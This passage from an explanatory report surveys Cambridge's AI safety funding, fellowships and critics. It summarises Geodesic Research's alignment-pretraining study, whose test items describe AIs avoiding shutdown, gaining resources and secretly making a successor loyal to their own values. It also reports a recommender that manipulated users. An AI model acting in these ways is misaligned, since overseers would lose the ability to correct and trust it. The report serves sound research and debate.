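CAISH received £164,884 for its programmes, events and salaries. Meridian received £717,807 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Meridian Operating Costs*, and Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs* (2024) dates the award to September 2024. The organisers of the one-week programme for new proposals also had Open Philanthropy in mind as the funder.

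Some money comes from other sources, including the British and Singaporean governments' AI institutes, but ERA, CAISH and Meridian would all be in difficulty if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. One funder's view of which risks matter can also affect what newcomers learn, which fellowships exist and which projects continue afterwards.

### Geodesic Research

Geodesic Research, a non-profit founded in July 2025, shows how these organisations can work together. Its two founders already had connections to Cambridge. Cameron Tice had taken a master's degree there and worked as an ERA research manager, and Puria Radmard was a doctoral student in theoretical neuroscience. Kyle O'Brien, who leads the research described below, joined them through the ERA fellowship. Geodesic's application for seed funding named Meridian as its fiscal sponsor, which meant that Meridian held its money and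 gave it a legal home. The team later recruited Nathalie Kirch, whom ERA had introduced, and Nathaniel Mitrani, whom Radmard had met at a CAISH talk. Geodesic is now separating from Meridian to become independent.

All three original members already had experience. O'Brien had worked at Microsoft and at EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models, and Tice had led a paper on detecting models that hide their abilities. In this case, Cambridge's programmes were most useful for bringing capable people together and giving them somewhere to work.

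Before Geodesic existed, its founders received $210,000 from Open Philanthropy and $124,660 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute then provided computing time worth about $500,000. Geodesic's first major paper depended on training language models from scratch, which few new non-profits can afford.

### Training a model on stories of good behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. Midtraining is a shorter stage that uses longer and better documents. In post-training, developers use example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers to turn the model into an assistant. Most work on making models behave well happens at this stage.

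Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model's earlier training text also affects its behaviour. The web contains many stories about AI systems that lie or seize power, and research papers warning that they might. A model trained on this text may behave like the AIs described in it when told that it is an AI assistant. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

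The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They pretrained each model on about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then midtrained it on about 50 billion more. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced dangerous choices. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news reports, textbook chapters and science fiction.

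The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, including a bad one that would help an AI keep its own goals, gain resources or avoid being switched off. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting them. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

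| Text used in training | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the new situations. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is more mixed. Removing text about AI helped, but adding more bad examples raised the score only slightly, and only in the situations the documents covered. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 and 51 per cent scores may reflect inconsistent choices more than a preference for bad behaviour.

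The effect was weaker after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time and the one trained on good examples 9 per cent, narrowing the gap from 36 percentage points to 25. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. If so, developers have little reason to remove every alarming story about AI from their data.

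The method requires fairly little extra training. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training worked almost as well as including them throughout; the finished models scored 15.2 per cent and 13.2 per cent respectively. A company could therefore apply the method to a model it already has. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

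However, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer on a test may still act differently when working for hours with real tools. The researchers could afford only one training run for each main version, and they left out the extended reinforcement learning that companies use to make models better at long tasks. O'Brien later pointed out that the method did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. He called the follow-up results modestly positive and said the new approach was not ready for production.

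Geodesic Research said in the post announcing its research plans that alignment pretraining was "not a one-size-fits-all solution" and that replications had already found alignment getting worse. It suspects that long reinforcement learning is the cause, and is testing on a 120-billion-parameter model whether alignment from pretraining can last through it. Geodesic also says that frontier AI companies already use its techniques in production. If that is right, a group that came together partly through ERA has affected how companies train their models within about a year of its founding.

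### Does the training work?

One group's success is weak evidence of how the typical participant fares. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counts more than 200 fellows and names 27 who work on reducing risks from AI, at organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. One works at Coefficient Giving, ERA's main funder. The 27 are fewer than one in seven fellows, and ERA chose them because they were still in the field. The share of fellows who stayed in the field could be much higher, but ERA does not give it. The list is also partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, although according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

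ERA expected to have supported just over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023, so most of the 200 have come since then, and many have had little time to build a career.

Even a high share would not show what the fellows would have done otherwise. One fellow from 2023 thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without ERA. Another, from 2025, credited ERA with a "big counterfactual impact" on Deep Ignorance, an earlier study that supplied the baseline model for Geodesic's experiment. Both accounts are believable, but ERA selected them. One of the former research managers who questioned the move to AI knew of a few rejected applicants who had found similar work anyway. ERA also takes people who are already entering the field. At least seven of the 24 fellows listed for summer 2026 had been through another programme in AI safety or policy, and one had completed both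 MATS and a second technical fellowship.

ERA could learn more about the fellowship's effect by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. It received more than 600 applications for 31 places in 2023, so many of the people it rejected must have been almost as promising as the fellows. If they entered the field at nearly the same rate as the fellows, the fellowship would be adding little beyond some useful contacts, whereas a much lower rate would be good evidence of its value.

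CAISH advertises that its alumni work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both CAISH and ERA draw mentors from frontier AI companies. Critics worry that such programmes supply talent to the companies creating the danger. A researcher who makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the skills needed for safety research are useful for building stronger models. ERA's FAQ does not address this objection. None of the 27 people on ERA's list of alumni works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but the list is selective, so it doesn't show how many other alumni do.

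Geodesic says its staff can do more good outside frontier AI companies, where they can publish all the details of their research for anyone to use. It admits that lacking the companies' inside knowledge makes the work harder. It still designs its methods for those companies to adopt, and takes advice from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that if powerful AI arrives soon, these companies will have an outsized influence on the future, so safety researchers need to change how the companies train their models. That argument is unlikely to reassure people who think the companies should not be building such models at all.

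## Cambridge's critics of the extinction argument, its supercomputers and its companies

Most people who work on AI in Cambridge develop medical tests, study police surveillance, run supercomputers or design chips, rather than trying to prevent human extinction. Some think the extinction argument is mistaken. The best known of these critics is Neil Lawrence, who chairs ai@cam, a university programme that helps researchers apply AI to science and public services.

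### Lawrence's case against a single scale of intelligence

Lawrence came to AI from engineering, after reading about neural networks in the mid-1990s while working on oil rigs. He later became Amazon's director of machine learning, and now holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The title of his book *The Atomic Human* (2024) refers to the Greek philosopher Democritus, who thought that repeatedly cutting matter in half would eventually leave an atom, a piece too small to cut. Machines have taken over heavy lifting, chess and translation, each time cutting away something that seemed distinctively human, and Lawrence asks whether there is a part of us that no machine can take.

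Lawrence begins by denying that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Artificial general intelligence is "kind of nonsense", he told Koetsier in *AGI*, an episode of the podcast TechFirst. He compared it to an "artificial general vehicle", which might be a bicycle, a pickup truck or a supersonic spy plane. Nobody can choose between them without knowing the journey. Improving a vehicle in one respect also tends to make it worse in another, since a van that carries more is heavier and slower. Lawrence thinks minds face similar trade-offs. A planner does better than an improviser when a task goes as expected but worse when it doesn't, and neither can know beforehand which will happen.

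The analogy works less well for software. A van can't turn into a bicycle halfway through a journey, but one AI system can make a plan, drop it and improvise, or run several copies of itself that try different approaches. The idea of general intelligence doesn't need an exact definition either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that people can recognise clear cases without knowing where the boundary lies. For example, humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't, however good they are at arithmetic.

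Lawrence also objects to the origins of the single scale. He traces the term "general intelligence" to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who he says was trying to support Francis Galton's theory that intelligence is a trait like height. Eugenicists then argued that Britain had to breed cleverer people to compete with Germany. Lawrence compares this to the claim that America needs better AI than China, a criticism similar to Ó hÉigeartaigh's of AI-race rhetoric. The history is a good reason to be suspicious of people who rank minds, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could outperform people at most of the things that give them control over the world.

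That question matters for David Krueger, whose account of the danger does not depend on a single scale. He gave this account in ai@cam's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), an interview published by Lawrence's own programme while Krueger still led his Cambridge research group. Developers are building systems that act with less and less human control. Such a system can learn the wrong goal, as the agent in CoinRun did, and even a tiny error in how its designers specify a goal can make it unsafe for the system to pursue that goal as hard as it can. Krueger also described a simulated recommendation system that was meant to match people with content they would like. It learned to do better by manipulating its users into becoming more predictable.

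None of this requires the system to resemble a person. A system that plans and persuades well could do a great deal of harm without the kind of intelligence that lets the American footballer Patrick Mahomes throw a pass without looking. Lawrence complains, with some justice, that AI researchers undervalue that kind of intelligence and prize chess and Go. Krueger's examples are weaker evidence of catastrophe. A simulated recommender shows that manipulation can arise unintentionally, which falls far short of showing that an AI system could permanently escape human control.

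### Bandwidth and vulnerability

Lawrence answers that the uncuttable part of a person consists of limitations, above all the limits on how people communicate. A brain computes far more than speech can convey. In slides for a talk to a sceptics' group in Bedford, Lawrence (2026) put human communication at 2,000 bits a minute and a computer's at 600 billion, which is 300 million times faster. Light is faster than a person walking by about the same factor. His extreme case is Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor who dictated a memoir by blinking, at about 6 bits a minute, after a stroke had paralysed almost all of his body.

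People get round the limit by guessing what others are thinking. Someone who knows a friend well can bring the right coffee without asking. Strangers can do something similar because their shared culture lets a few words convey a great deal. Until recently, computers could not draw on that culture. Lawrence thinks large language models have acquired something analogous to it by learning to predict the next word in vast quantities of human writing, and he calls them "human-analogue machines". He is enthusiastic about them because they let ordinary people direct a computer in their own words, and he compares their importance to that of inventing writing and printing at the same time.

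This is a plausible account of why human intelligence developed as it did, but it gives little reassurance about machines. If an AI system can pass on what it has learned 300 million times faster than a person can speak, it seems to have an advantage over people. Hawking used a similar contrast between fast computers and slow biology to argue that people could not compete. A model that has absorbed human culture is also better able to manipulate people, which is one of Krueger's worries.

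By late 2026 the best AI systems could finish software projects that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations. This makes it harder to argue that trade-offs will keep any one system from being good at many things, and it means that the capable, independent systems Krueger described already exist. These abilities do not show that the systems think as people do. *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap* (Lawrence, 2019) distinguishes emulating human intelligence from understanding it, and better emulation does not remove that distinction. Greater ability also does not show what goals future systems will have or who should control them.

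Lawrence's argument about who should make decisions depends less on what AI can do than the rest of his case. He wants the people who decide about health, schooling or prison to know what it is like to lose someone they love, and to have something to lose themselves. A corrupt judge risks disgrace, but a machine has no reputation or family to lose, so it cannot be answerable in the same way. Lawrence compares handing difficult cases to an algorithm with a practice in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, under which judges had the accused thrown into the river and left the verdict to the river god. This appeals to judges because someone else is then responsible for any mistake.

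Krueger could agree with all of that and still worry about whether people will be able to keep for themselves what Lawrence says they should. A company that loses customers by keeping humans in charge may stop doing so.

### Which dangers Lawrence puts first

Lawrence is more afraid of the people who own AI than of AI itself. Engelsberg Ideas' *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, a review of the book, quotes his description of a "digital oligarchy" whose power comes from collecting personal data. He told Koetsier that the idea of existential risk from AI conflates a great imbalance of power with machines making decisions without people. He thinks the imbalance of power is bad on its own, and expects it to cause serious trouble before machine decisions do, because a world that depends on a few suppliers is fragile. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike,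 crashed millions of computers.

That last step is a prediction about the order of events, and one bad software update is weak evidence for it. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days. A society can also face both dangers at once, and a company with too much power might itself build a system it cannot control.

His favourite comparison is with damage to the natural world. James Watt worried that a steam engine's boiler might burst, but he could not have known what burning coal would do to the climate two centuries later. Lawrence thinks that AI will similarly undermine human culture through many decisions whose effects nobody understands, rather than through a superintelligence. But the example could equally count against Lawrence. Sensible engineers who worked closely with the steam engine had no way to foresee its worst consequence, so experience of deploying AI today may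 be a poor guide to its largest risks.

He favours competition law and local control. He would like a teacher in Quebec with a good idea for French-speaking pupils to be able to build it without waiting for Google to take an interest. He is dismissive of groups of thinkers who sit in an office and try to work out centrally what might go wrong, and he thinks they should be listening to nurses, teachers and police officers. He did not name CSER, but the criticism applies to much of what existential-risk centres do.

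### ai@cam

ai@cam, which began work in 2023, puts this approach into practice. In its first year it gave about £150,000 each to five projects, on mental health, fertility, language, climate and public services, according to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). By the second, researchers from 58 departments had taken part, and its policy staff had published five briefs and advised nine government departments, as ai@cam's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) records.

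ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 29 projects and more than 750 researchers trained in a single year. That is several times as many people as ERA has ever trained, although a short course in using AI for science is a much smaller commitment than a full-time fellowship. One team has developed a tool for predicting dementia that ai@cam describes as three times more sensitive than current practice. Another forecasts wheat disease in nine countries. Six projects pair researchers with councils, including one that uses the cameras on refuse lorries to spot illegally dumped rubbish. ai@cam asked more than 120 residents of Cambridgeshire what they thought of AI in local government, and used their answers when it set the criteria for choosing these projects.

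Administrators wanted AI to check whether students had chosen a permitted combination of exam papers, but found that an ordinary computer program could do most of the checking. AI helped to write and check the code, and a task that had taken weeks of staff time now takes seconds.

Most of the headline numbers measure activity, and they come from ai@cam, which is seeking more money. The £150 million in funding bids that it says it supported is the total applicants requested. Its main research projects have so far won more than £300,000 in follow-on grants. The better test will be whether hospitals and councils still use the tools a few years after the seed funding ends.

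The 2025–26 report does not mention extinction, but ai@cam has some ties to the safety community. The economist Diane Coyle sits on its steering group and co-wrote the paper on governing AI through compute. ai@cam and Geodesic Research have very different ideas of what makes AI dangerous, but the UK AI Security Institute has helped to fund both. It provided more than £200,000 for an ai@cam project that is writing guidance for councils on using AI.

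### The Minderoo Centre

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy shares Lawrence's concern with power. It studies how democracies can hold technology companies, and governments that use their products, to account. The centre opened at the university in 2020 with money from the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

In 2022 its researchers assessed three uses of facial recognition by the Metropolitan and South Wales police against a set of legal and ethical standards. All three failed to meet them, and the researchers called for a ban on police use of the technology in public places. The harm from facial recognition does not depend on AI becoming more capable. A camera that misidentifies someone in a crowd already harms that person, and a more accurate one may make it easier for the state to track the public.

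More recently the centre has examined Britain's dependence on foreign AI companies. In July 2025 ai@cam brought together more than 50 people to advise the government on sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build or control the AI it relies on. The Minderoo Centre and the university's Bennett School of Public Policy collaborated on the resulting brief, which found a strong research base but poor coordination. Officials handle research funding, industrial strategy, competition law and government purchasing separately, and the gaps between these policies leave the country dependent on suppliers it does not control.

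The centre's current position is hard to judge. Its executive director, Gina Neff, left ai@cam's steering group in autumn 2025. ai@cam still called her the centre's executive director in July 2026, but that may be the title she held when she left the group. The centre has no obvious tie to the extinction-risk researchers, though both work on some of the same companies.

### Timothy Gowers changes his mind about the question

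Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, also used to give the extinction argument little weight. He now holds a chair at the Collège de France in Paris but remains a fellow of Trinity College, Cambridge.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was unclear whether an AI could want anything. The recording was never released. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) decided that his objection was the kind that occurs to people when they first hear about the subject, and to which the other side has had answers for years. The CoinRun agent suggests one such answer, since whether it "wanted" to run past the coin makes no practical difference.

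Gowers did not settle on a probability. He wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position, and hoped only to move a few people towards taking the problem seriously. Climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice". He admitted that he had avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared what he would then have to do about it. He asked whether, if he came to believe in a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without trying to reduce it.

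Just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and in September he set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel, giving his own uncertainty as the reason. He also repeated the calculation that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. Rees makes much the same calculation. It assumes that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, which nobody has shown, and Gowers says that Tsimerman himself expects an international treaty to do far more.

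### Dawn

Cambridge also has a supercomputer for AI research, Dawn, which the university built with Dell, Intel and StackHPC, a British company that specialises in supercomputer software. Dawn has 1,024 Intel graphics processors and came into use around the end of 2023. It is part of the government's AI Research Resource, along with the much larger Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers and small companies anywhere in Britain can apply for free time on the resource. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the Cambridge part of the resource six times more powerful, using AMD chips, with the new capacity due that spring.

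ai@cam recruited Dawn's first users within the university. They came from 20 departments with 46 projects, and ai@cam notes that 26 of the people leading them were PhD students, who rarely get early access to a machine of this size. ai@cam presents them as scientific projects and mentions no AI safety research among them. Geodesic trained its language models on Isambard-AI instead. The obstacle is probably not distance, since researchers use these machines remotely, but which one has the chips and software that a project needs.

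### Arm and Microsoft

Arm, the city's most important technology company, designs processors. Other companies pay it a fee to use a design and a royalty on every chip they sell that uses it. Nearly every smartphone contains an Arm-designed processor. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and kept about 90% of the shares when it listed the company on Nasdaq in 2023.

Export controls affect Arm even though it has traditionally sold designs, not chips. Under British and American rules, it needs a licence to supply its most powerful server designs to China, which provided about a quarter of its revenue in the year before the listing. The growth of AI data centres has given it new customers elsewhere. In March 2026 it announced its first finished chip, a data-centre processor with Meta as an early customer. Arm named it the AGI CPU, after artificial general intelligence, an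 idea Lawrence calls nonsense. Selling a chip could bring in far more than collecting a royalty on one, but it puts Arm in competition with companies that build server processors from its designs.

Microsoft opened its first research laboratory outside the United States in Cambridge in 1997. Some of its researchers are developing a computer that does part of its calculation with light, hoping to run AI on much less energy. Others worked with Ninja Theory, a Cambridge games studio, on Muse, a model that learned from recordings of people playing one of the studio's games and can generate new sequences of play. The laboratory also has a long-running project to store data in glass.

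Neither company appears to have a formal partnership with CSER, CFI or the city's training programmes. Arm's work is relevant to the compute paper's more speculative proposals, because engineers would have to design any licensing or approval controls into the chips. Arm employs many of the people in Cambridge who would know whether that could work.
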